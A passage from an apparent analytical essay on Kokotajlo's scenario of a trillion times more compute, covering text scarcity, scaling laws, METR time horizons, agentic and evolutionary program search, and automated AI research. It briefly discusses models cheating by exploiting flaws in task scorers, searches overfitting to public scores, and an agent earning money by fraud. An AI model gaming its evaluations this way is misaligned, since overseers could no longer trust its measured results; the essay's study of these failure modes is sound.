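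Developers now often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model costs less to run. The developers in Kokotajlo's scenario would have the same reason to make GPT-7 smaller, since they plan to run it an enormous number of times.

### Whether enough data exists

The Compute Fairy provides more compute but no extra text. In 2020, Finnveden counted slightly more than 10^12 tokens in Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages. He added about 4×10^12 words in digitized books and perhaps 10^12 spoken on YouTube, and thought developers could probably find at least ten times as much data as Common Crawl held. LLaMA-3 was later trained on 1.5×10^13 tokens, which is more than ten times his Common Crawl count. Epoch AI's *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) estimates the total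 stock of public human text at about 3×10^14 tokens, with a 90% interval from 10^14 to 10^15.

GPT-7 as Kokotajlo sketched it would need more than 300 times the stock of public text, and the Chinchilla version about 1,500 times. If developers kept to 20 tokens per parameter and used each public text once, they would run out of text at about 3×10^28 FLOP, less than a millionth of the budget. The last column of this table uses Hoffmann's published fit to predict how far the loss would be above its floor, E.

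| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.75×10^11 | 3×10^11 | 3×10^23 | 0.31 |
| All public text, used once | 1.5×10^13 | 3×10^14 | 3×10^28 | 0.05 |
| GPT-7, Kokotajlo's proportions | 10^17 | 10^17 | 6×10^34 | 0.008 |
| GPT-7, Chinchilla proportions | 2.2×10^16 | 4.5×10^17 | 6×10^34 | 0.006 |

No one has tested the formula anywhere near the scale of the bottom rows, so their exact values are unreliable. But if the formula's shape is roughly right, the text shortage does less damage than one would expect from the token counts. A model trained on existing public text would eliminate about 84% of GPT-3's avoidable error, compared with 97% or 98% for GPT-7. The choice between Kokotajlo's proportions and Chinchilla's makes much less difference.

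Kokotajlo counted on video and audio to supply most of the rest. YouTube has reported that users upload about 500 hours of video every minute, which is nearly 10^12 seconds a year. Ten years of uploads would provide 10^17 tokens only if each second became about 10,000 tokens. Developers could encode video that finely, but successive frames are so similar that the model would learn very little from most of those tokens. Finnveden also expected video to be less informative per byte, and wouldn't have been shocked if poorer sources made training ten times more expensive. Video does contain things that people seldom write down, such as how a towel folds.

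Another source is synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for later models to learn from. Quantity isn't a problem with this budget, since a model of GPT-3's size could write 4.5×10^17 tokens for under 2×10^29 FLOP. However, a model that invents a historical fact adds an error to the data, and another billion pages from the same model won't correct it. Synthetic data is most useful where something outside the model can check the answers, as with AlphaProof's hundred million machine-made proofs. GPT-7's training data would therefore be weighted heavily toward mathematics, programming and anything else that a computer can verify.

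### From better prediction to useful ability

Kokotajlo's figure of 25% of GPT-3's loss came from power laws with no floor. Hoffmann's fit includes a floor, E, of 1.69, so the predicted loss falls only 15%, from 2.00 for GPT-3 to 1.70 for GPT-7. The geometric average of the probability given to the correct token rises from about 14% to about 18%. A commenter on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden's later update, found the floor surprisingly high, since earlier claims put the loss of an ideal predictor at about 0.7. Another replied that the two numbers use different units of text and can't be compared.

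A small change in average loss can still accompany a large change in ability. Many tokens are easy for any decent model to predict, and many others, such as the name of a new character in a novel, are nearly unpredictable. Only a few depend on something like understanding the final step of a proof. Those few are the ones that matter here, but they contribute little to the average.

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) defends the view that neural networks become ever more intelligent as growing compute allows them to reach sufficient scale. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist reconstructed the case for expecting this of language models:

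1. Developers can keep lowering the loss with more compute and data, without new ideas.
2. The loss may continue to fall until only true randomness in the text remains.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in human writing would have a large share of all human abilities, since it could continue an advanced mathematics textbook or a debate between leading economists.
4. The abilities arrive early enough, as the loss falls, for an affordable increase in scale to make a real difference.

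Nostalgebraist accepted every step of the argument except the last. The abilities people care about might depend on removing the last bit of loss, which could take a hundred orders of magnitude more scaling. The main evidence against this was that GPT-3 seemed much smarter than GPT-2, but he thought the tests behind that claim were poor. They showed GPT-3 a few solved examples and let it continue. A larger model may score better because it is better at inferring what the tester wants. BERT-Large, which is about 500 times smaller, did about as well on most tasks once developers had trained it further on each one. Either the tests failed to measure much of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added surprisingly little.

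Finnveden tried to measure how ability relates to loss. OpenAI had tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on many benchmarks, which he grouped into eleven categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Because all eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small ones, he plotted scores against loss instead of model size. He fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves, then used the 2020 scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to reach each loss. Scores in most categories improved steadily and at similar rates. Scores for arithmetic and unscrambling letters stayed flat and then rose quickly, probably because a model can solve nearly all such problems once it has learned the method.

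On these curves, getting close to the best possible scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, and more likely than not no more than five or six. GPT-4 later used roughly 60 times GPT-3's compute, and its scores were close to the trend, although only four benchmarks allowed the comparison. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* repeated this kind of forecast with more models, hiding the results of the largest ones and predicting them from the rest. Its predictions of average scores across many tasks were off by about 6 percentage points when made one order of magnitude of compute ahead.

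This partly answers nostalgebraist's doubt, since useful improvement did come with affordable increases in scale. It is little evidence of what GPT-7 could do, since GPT-7 has eleven extra orders of magnitude and would have reached near-perfect scores on these benchmarks halfway through them. Finnveden thought that such scores would be more than enough to automate customer service and much of the work of personal and research assistants, but probably not most of the economy. None of the benchmarks tested whether a model could make long-term plans or produce new scientific ideas.

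Finnveden also criticized Branwen's estimate that a brain-sized model would predict text as well as people do after 10^30 FLOP. Branwen based it on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, on which GPT-3 seemed to make about twice the human error. He assumed that this error would fall as slowly as the general loss, and calculated that halving it would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden objected that errors on LAMBADA were falling much faster, that the calculation ignored the expected change in the scaling law, and that nobody had a source for the human score. He suggested instead that about 10^27 FLOP might be enough if the benchmark trends continued, and about 10^30 if they slowed to the general rate. If anything, his criticism suggests that human-level text prediction would take less compute than Branwen estimated. But the agreement between 10^30 FLOP and the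 size of a brain, which Kokotajlo mentions, is much weaker evidence than it appears.

### Skills that take months to show results

Horizon length, Cotra's term for how long it takes to find out whether a decision was good, raises a more serious difficulty for GPT-7. A language model gets a useful training signal from every token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second, but in much important work the signal takes months to arrive. GPT-7's 10^17 tokens amount to about 800 million years of reading, or only 8×10^8 year-long examples. Cotra expects a network the size of a brain to need about 10^14 training signals, and GPT-7 is much larger than a brain.

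Cotra argues for such long examples because she thinks a transformative model has to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person does. GPT-3 had processed about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still less useful than a human in almost every language job. The standard training algorithm hasn't become dramatically more efficient in decades, so she expected developers to rely on meta-learning, or training a model to be a good learner. To find out which of two models learns a profession better, developers have to let both practice it for a while. Evolution made such comparisons over generations lasting months or years, so she started by assuming a similar horizon.

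Cotra then gave several reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. People can reward a step that looks sensible without waiting for the final result, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A long decision may consist of short pieces of reasoning that a model can learn separately. Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones, as the rules of addition do. And the long-term part of a task may be simple. OpenAI's agent for the game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes, yet it beat people in matches that lasted about twenty minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for its mediocre strategy.

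The answer depends on how the difficulty of a job is spread over these timescales. In one of Cotra's models, horizons range from one second to about 32 years. A fraction q of the training examples teaches skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder teaches skills with the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, which changes the compute needed for training by a factor of about 150,000. Nobody had a way to measure q. Cotra began by leaning toward long horizons and ended up very uncertain.

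Finnveden's extrapolation puts near-perfect benchmark scores at roughly 3×10^14 parameters, which is Cotra's central estimate. This is some support for her view of model size, but all of his benchmarks were short tasks, so the result is not evidence about longer horizons.

### What measured time horizons show

Since 2025 there has been a partial test of whether models can learn long tasks only from equally long training signals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and compares their success with how long skilled people need for the same work. It fits a curve to the chance of success as tasks get longer, and the length at which that chance is 50% is the model's time horizon. This differs from Cotra's horizon length, which concerns the feedback a model gets in training. But if models did need equally long signals, one would expect performance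 to collapse soon after tasks became longer than the feedback.

So far, language models have become able to complete longer tasks, measured by how long they take people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" in May. The January report put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and by Anthropic put it at about four months.

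Sixteen hours is longer than the nine hours at the center of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. So either training on short tasks teaches models to do longer ones fairly well, or developers have found affordable ways to train on longer tasks. Either explanation makes the most pessimistic assumptions about q harder to defend. But the results don't settle the question for work that takes months, and the measurements have several weaknesses.

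METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its collection has too few tasks that long. This is why Mythos Preview's result is stated as "at least", and why the trend could have continued, sped up or slowed down since the spring without the tests showing it. METR also described its June results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

A 50% success rate is also far too low for most jobs. In November 2025, METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%. The UK institute estimates that the 80% horizon has been growing quickly too, doubling every 4.2 months, but a company that wants to leave a model alone with a task needs a success rate closer to 99%.

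Some tasks let a model cheat by exploiting a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the work. If testers count those runs as successes, the measured horizon is longer, but if they count them as failures, they may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. The more often models cheat, the more the measured horizon depends on how testers count these runs.

The tasks are self-contained and have results that a computer can check. Developers can also train models most effectively on tasks of this kind. A two-day programming task is less like two days of an engineer's job than you might expect from their equal length, because the engineer also has to find out what colleagues want and remember what went wrong last month.

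### What larger models have delivered since 2020

Most benchmarks from GPT-3's time are now too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, which makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 14 or 15 points a year from 2024 on, almost twice as fast as before, with no sign of a plateau. The index has no natural unit, so it cannot show how many more points would make AI transformative.

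Only some of these gains came from larger models and more text. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was its largest model at the time and a fairly pure test of more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-5 replaced it six months later and was clearly better, although Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it probably took less compute in total. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems gave a larger improvement for the same money. It lacked the time and computers to apply this training at full strength to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it used a smaller one. Epoch expected training compute to grow again once OpenAI had more hardware.

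Pretraining still worked in 2025, but it was therefore no longer the best use of an additional dollar. This matters less for GPT-7, because a trillion times more compute would be enough for both a huge model and a great deal of reinforcement learning. But it does weaken any forecast that attributes the progress since 2020 to next-token prediction alone. Some of that progress came from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, neither of which is part of Kokotajlo's recipe for GPT-7.

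### What skeptics still doubt

In 2021 nostalgebraist expected larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine writing but wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. By the time he published the draft, he no longer endorsed all of it. The forecast was wrong about products, since a system that does two days of programming can do something GPT-2 could not. It is harder to judge for models that only learn to predict text, because no leading developer now stops at that stage of training. He had also complained that tests of language models weren't designed to draw out their abilities, as experiments with food at the end of a maze are. Reinforcement learning does draw them out, so part of the recent progress may consist of abilities that pretraining had already produced.

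Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, still holds that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. The French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he called them "not a viable path". He argues that text leaves out too much about the physical world, and that a machine should use video and other sensory data to learn how the world responds to its actions. Adding video to GPT-7 wouldn't fully satisfy him, because he thinks predicting every detail of an image wastes effort on unpredictable, unimportant details. He wants a system to predict a more abstract summary of what happens next.

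According to the newspaper Expansión, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence. He has long argued that neural networks generalize unreliably to examples unlike those they were trained on, and that they need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he counts the success of models that write and run ordinary computer code as evidence for this view.

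He may be right, but this is a weak objection to the program, because developers in Kokotajlo's world can also give GPT-7 a code interpreter, and the economic effects would be the same whichever theory of intelligence deserved the credit. LeCun's claim is about human-level intelligence, but a system could be transformative through research and software while still being worse than a child at tidying a room. The more specific skeptical claim, that language models can't cope with anything truly new, has become hard to reconcile with their recent results on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

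The skeptics have a stronger case about learning on the job, which is related to Cotra's argument about horizons. A new employee who makes a mistake in January usually doesn't repeat it in June. Language models can keep notes and adapt within a session, but their parameters normally stay fixed between training runs. METR's tests cannot detect this weakness because a model begins each task without experience of the earlier ones. A better test would put a model in an unfamiliar job for six months and compare its improvement with that of a person hired the same day.

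## Language models organized into programs and improved by selection

Kokotajlo's second research program, Amp(GPT-7), combines the GPT-7 model with programs built around it and selection among those programs. "Amp" is short for "amplification."

Members of the public would first write a large library of functions, most of them prompts that each make GPT-7 do one job. One function might break a vague question into specific ones, and another might score a text for accuracy. Others would do things outside the model, such as search the web. The developers would then fine-tune GPT-7 on the library, meaning they would train it further on a small, specialized set of examples, to teach it to call the functions and write new ones.

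Larger functions would split a task into parts and combine the results. To check an article, one function could list its factual claims, a second could write a search query for each claim, and a third could compare each claim with its search results. A function that writes articles could use the fact-checker as a single step. Kokotajlo compared these structures to bureaucracies. The largest would be agents that take in information, write notes for later, make plans and carry them out.

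In the last step, selection, the developers give 50,000 of these programs internet access and run each one for 10^8 calls to GPT-7, or about three subjective years if each call counts as one second. They score the programs, reproduce the best ones, and repeat this for 50,000 generations. Kokotajlo did not say what the score would measure, which is the hardest part of the design to specify.

### What the search would cost

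Kokotajlo counted six FLOP per parameter for each call, so the search costs

50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 × 10^17 × 6 = 1.5×10^35 FLOP.

The factor of six in this estimate applies to training. Running the model takes only two FLOP per parameter per token, which lowers the total to 5×10^34 FLOP. But each call involves many tokens, because the model has to read its instructions and write an answer. At 1,000 tokens per call, the search takes 5×10^37 FLOP, or 500 times the whole compute budget.

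The developers could still run a smaller search. After training GPT-7 they would have 4×10^34 FLOP left, enough for about 1,400 programs over 1,400 generations. Or they could run the full search with a smaller model. The largest model that public text can support at 20 tokens per parameter has 1.5×10^13 parameters, and searching with it would take 7.5×10^33 FLOP, less than a tenth of their total compute. The shortage of text therefore makes the full search feasible, though with a weaker model than Kokotajlo had in mind.

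Time is a separate problem, because 50,000 generations require 5×10^12 consecutive calls if each program makes its calls one at a time. Finishing within five years would require each call to take about 30 microseconds. The Compute Fairy's processors might be that fast, but websites and people respond more slowly. The programs would have to make many calls in parallel, or practice mostly on self-contained tasks and simulations.

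In his review, nostalgebraist pointed out that developers could have run a small version of Amp with GPT-3. For roughly the cost of training GPT-3, they could have bred about 1,600 programs for 1,600 generations, running each program for about one subjective day. (He gives 10,000 calls per program, but 100,000 calls matches both the subjective day and the budget.) He asked why nobody had done this and, if 1,600 generations were too few, what they were too few to achieve.

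Compute was one obstacle. With the same two corrections, the GPT-3 version would take about 9×10^25 FLOP, some 300 times GPT-3's training compute and about five times GPT-4's. GPT-3 was also too unreliable for long programs. If each step works 95% of the time and one failure ruins the result, a 100-step program succeeds less than 1% of the time. Finally, no one had a good way to score a general-purpose agent automatically.

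Selection alone provides little information, as a rough calculation shows. If the developers copy only the best program in each generation, learning which of 50,000 programs won provides at most log2(50,000), or about 16 bits, and requires running all 50,000 for three subjective years each. Over 50,000 generations this adds up to about 100 kilobytes, which is enough to specify a fairly large program but is very little information for 10^35 FLOP. A practical search has to obtain more information from each trial than which program won.

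### Agents and reasoning models

Developers have since built much of Amp's first stage, though with less bureaucracy than Kokotajlo expected. A typical agent is a language model running in a loop with a few general tools. The model reads the task and outputs an action, such as running a command or editing a file. The surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. The model does most of the splitting and planning itself, whereas Kokotajlo imagined people writing a separate function for each step.

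Models became better at this partly because developers applied reinforcement learning to reasoning. The model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before answering a math or programming problem. A checker tests the answer, and training makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely. This is also a kind of selection, but it changes the model's parameters rather than the program around the model, which is what Amp changes.

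Reinforcement learning improves performance in two ways. It makes the model's reasoning better, and it teaches the model to make good use of more inference compute (the compute used to run a model after training). When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published charts of both effects on AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for the later model o3 agrees fairly well, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

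So reinforcement learning needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute as inference for the same gain. This estimate is rough because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its o1 charts and has not published training curves for other benchmarks. A plausible reason for the difference is that in reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, while in ordinary pretraining every token provides a correction.

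Despite this inefficiency, scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers had used so little of it. It probably added only about 1% to the training cost of the earliest reasoning models, so a tenfold increase added little to the total. By July 2025, xAI was reporting about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in Grok 4. From that point, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. More inference costs less per unit of improvement, but users pay for it every time they run the model.

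Epoch AI estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. By the rule above, reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase for the same gain, which no company can afford. But Kokotajlo's developers would have a trillion times more compute. Pretraining on all public text takes only 3×10^28 FLOP, and a million times that is 3×10^34, or 30% of their budget. They could get at least one such gain after running out of text, if the trend lasted that long and they had enough problems with checkable answers.

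### Searches in which models write the programs

Amp's second stage, breeding programs, also exists now on a much smaller scale. Older evolutionary methods changed programs at random, which usually broke them. *Evolution through Large Models*, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places early in this line of work, used a language model trained on code to write the changes. A model can read a program, guess what is wrong with it and write a sensible alternative, so each trial draws on much more knowledge than a random mutation does.

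Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the best-known system of this kind. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and shows some of the better ones to Google's Gemini models, which propose changes. A fast model proposes many changes, and a stronger model proposes fewer but better ones. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the scores determine which programs appear in later prompts. The user typically supplies the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains.

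Another system applies this idea to the agent itself. A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with one coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, and repeated these steps 80 times:

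1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own coding attempts and propose a new feature.
3. Have it write that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on coding tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive also keeps weak agents, because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

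The Darwin Gödel Machine suggested improvements using a fixed procedure that its designers had written specifically for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced a successor whose agents could rewrite that procedure too. The researchers tested the system on other kinds of work, including predicting whether conferences had accepted papers about AI and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot.

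| System | What the search changed | What the score measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers | Number of multiplications | 48, one fewer than a method from 1969 |
| AlphaEvolve | A heavily used piece of Gemini's code | Running speed | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own tools and workflow | Share of SWE-bench coding tasks solved | From 20% to 50% |
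| Hyperagents | An agent that reviews papers, and its way of improving itself | Agreement with real acceptance decisions | From 0% to 71% |
| Hyperagents | An agent that writes rewards for a robot, and its way of improving itself | Performance of the robot after training | From 0.060 to 0.372 |

AlphaEvolve has the strongest results, because some of them are in practical use. Its rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. On a set of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed uses in many other fields. The system helped an existing neural network find workable solutions to a power grid problem 88% of the time, up from 14%, and suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier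 ones.

These results are successes that the company selected and reported itself. Outsiders can check the mathematical constructions but not the savings inside Google's data centers. The method does have some independent support. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system of the same name matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the approach does not depend on Google's software or models.

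The coding results need more caution. The Darwin Gödel Machine found sensible features, such as viewing a few lines instead of a whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best one. These features also worked with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. This supports Kokotajlo's view that the program around a model matters a great deal. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a very simple agent, and their best one only about equaled the best hand-designed open-source agent, so a company that already had a good agent would gain less.

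On Polyglot, a second coding benchmark, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% on the full set, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favors agents that were lucky on the chosen tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench showing that models had seen some of its problems in training, and that many of the problems models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions. These flaws make the exact SWE-bench scores less meaningful, but they don't explain the rise from 20% to 50%, since the agents used the same model throughout.

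The first agent scored 0% on paper review because it failed to answer in the required format, so the rise from that score is misleading. Fairer comparisons are with a hand-designed reviewer, which scored 63%, and a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task, which scored 59%. The improved agent's score was not significantly different, statistically, from the adapted machine's. Agents from the paper-review and robot runs were also much better than the original agent at producing new agents for a different task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They had gained generally useful features, such as a memory and a record of which changes had worked.

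This is a small example of what Amp would need, a search that gets better at searching, but it is not evidence of a runaway process. *Hyperagents* kept the language model, the tests and the main rule for choosing parents fixed, and stated that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. In both systems, the search could recombine the model's existing abilities but could not make the model itself more capable. Kokotajlo's library, by contrast, included a function for fine-tuning new copies of GPT-7. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left that kind of change to future work because training models is so expensive, an obstacle that a trillion times more compute would remove.

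*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors designed to get more out of each trial. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, because a high-scoring agent may produce poor offspring. Live-SWE-Agent writes new tools for itself while working on a task, without a separate period of evolution.

### Where selection works and where it stalls

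In most of these successes, a computer can quickly and automatically calculate a score that closely matches what people want. It can count multiplications or time a piece of code in seconds, and a faster program that gives the same answers is better. Because scoring is so quick, a search can go through thousands of failed attempts.

Running an evolutionary search for more generations does not reliably bring more progress. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four evolutionary systems on mathematical problems and competitive programming tasks, with 100 iterations per run. The typical programming run found its best program about halfway through, and the typical mathematics run about three quarters of the way through. The best program was usually only four to six changes away from the starting point, so most of the compute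 went to branches that did not contribute to it.

About 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The models also spent much of their effort adjusting numbers in existing programs, although structural changes were more likely to raise the score. To find out how much of the progress came from such adjustments, the researchers took programs from the middle of the mathematics runs and tuned their numbers with a standard optimization method, using only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the whole run.

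These runs were about 500 times shorter than Amp's 50,000 generations, and better models or better search rules might repeat themselves less. The results still undermine the assumption that a search keeps finding new things for as long as it runs. They also partly answer nostalgebraist's question about the number of generations. For these tasks and models, most of the improvement came from a few good structural ideas early in the run, and later iterations often added little that ordinary tuning could not.

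A search can also fail when its score differs from the real goal. The programming tasks in the study had a public score available to the search and a hidden private score. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems tested, improving the public score in ways that did not carry over to the private one. On one problem, one system gained about 1,600 private rating points, while another lost about 1,600 even though its public score had risen. Longer searches have more opportunities to exploit such differences, and one with 2.5 billion program runs would probably find nearly every flaw in its scoring rule.

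People also have to write the scoring rules. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematics experiments within hours because the problems already had exact definitions. By contrast, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scoring rules that guided the system to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only when a program satisfied the request in an unhelpful way.

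The difficulty is much greater for a general agent like Amp's. Developers could score the programs on money earned, but a program can earn money by fraud. They could have GPT-7 grade the results, but then selection would favor whatever GPT-7 overrates. A broad set of private tests is better, and a trillion times more compute would let developers run a huge number of them. Somebody still has to write tests that reward the right behavior, and tests of projects that take years are the hardest to write.

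### Evidence from AI research

AI research is the most important task for this program, because an Amp that could do it could improve its own model. Automatic selection suits parts of AI research very well because their results are easy to measure, such as the speed of a program, the loss of a small model or the score on a benchmark. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% through work of this kind. There is no comparable score for how well an Amp chooses a research question or judges whether an experiment answers it.

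Most measurements of how much research AI already does come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The company acknowledges that its own models made these ratings. They might overestimate how much another model led, and nobody outside the company has repeated the exercise.

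OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurement, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

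Kirgis and colleagues provided an independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result. Two cases make a very small sample, and developers have released stronger models since July. But the judges knew these questions better than anyone else, and the agents failed at the kind of work where automatic scoring helps least.

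Anthropic has also looked for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress and has not found one. This is compatible with its index. If the index measured shares of working time and Claude did its 26% instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the work as a whole would go only about 35% faster. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. The share of code that Claude writes is even less informative about the pace of progress, because researchers also spend time choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results.

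With a trillion times more compute, researchers could run an experiment that now takes months with almost no wait, and Amp could try thousands of variations at once. The remaining delays would come from deciding what to try and whether the result means anything. For much of AI research, training a full-sized model would show directly whether a change improves performance. Selection would therefore go further in AI research in Kokotajlo's world than it can today, when each such trial is very expensive.

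## Evolving intelligence in a virtual world

Kokotajlo's third research program would repeat natural selection, the only process that has ever produced human intelligence. Its purpose is to find anything essential to intelligence that the neural networks of 2020 may lack. A search that breeds programs built around GPT-7 may never find it, because it would mostly recombine what the model had already learned. Kokotajlo named the program Crystal Nights after a short story by Greg Egan, in which a wealthy businessman breeds intelligent software creatures on an extremely fast computer.

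*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* describes a version in which developers build a planet-sized virtual world with more realistic physics than any video game. They fill it with primitive creatures with widely varied bodies and brains. Each creature's virtual genome is a library of code that builds its body and mind, including how it learns during its life. Genomes mutate, and parents exchange pieces of code when they reproduce. Creatures that survive and breed pass on their code, and this process continues for a billion simulated years if necessary.

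This makes the program a hedge against the others failing. In a later comment, Kokotajlo guessed a 20% chance that language-model scaling laws would level off within the next six orders of magnitude of compute. That would probably make the amplified language model fail, but he didn't think it would affect simulated evolution.

### The evolution anchor

Cotra estimated the computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons by multiplying three numbers:

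- Duration. Nervous systems are somewhere between 600 million and a billion years old, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds.
- Population. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive at any time. She took 10^21 as the typical number of creatures.
- Computation per creature. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses, so she assumed 10^4 FLOP per second.

The total is 10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

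A worm can stand in for the average ancestor because tiny animals have probably been abundant throughout evolutionary history. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second each do about 7×10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as all the nematodes together, but there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of that history.

On these figures, evolution ran at 10^25 FLOP per second. Kokotajlo's budget of 10^35 FLOP would cover 10^10 seconds of evolution, or about 300 years. The compute used to train AlphaStar would cover a hundredth of a second. Cotra found this encouraging because, if artificial learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, probably something like tiny jellyfish.

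*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) made an older estimate based on neurons instead of worms. It assumed that each of the world's 10^19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. The compute needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, the Hodgkin-Huxley model of a neuron's electrical behavior takes 1.2 million, and models that divide each neuron into many compartments take up to 10,000 times more than Hodgkin-Huxley. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units could need 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the simple model.

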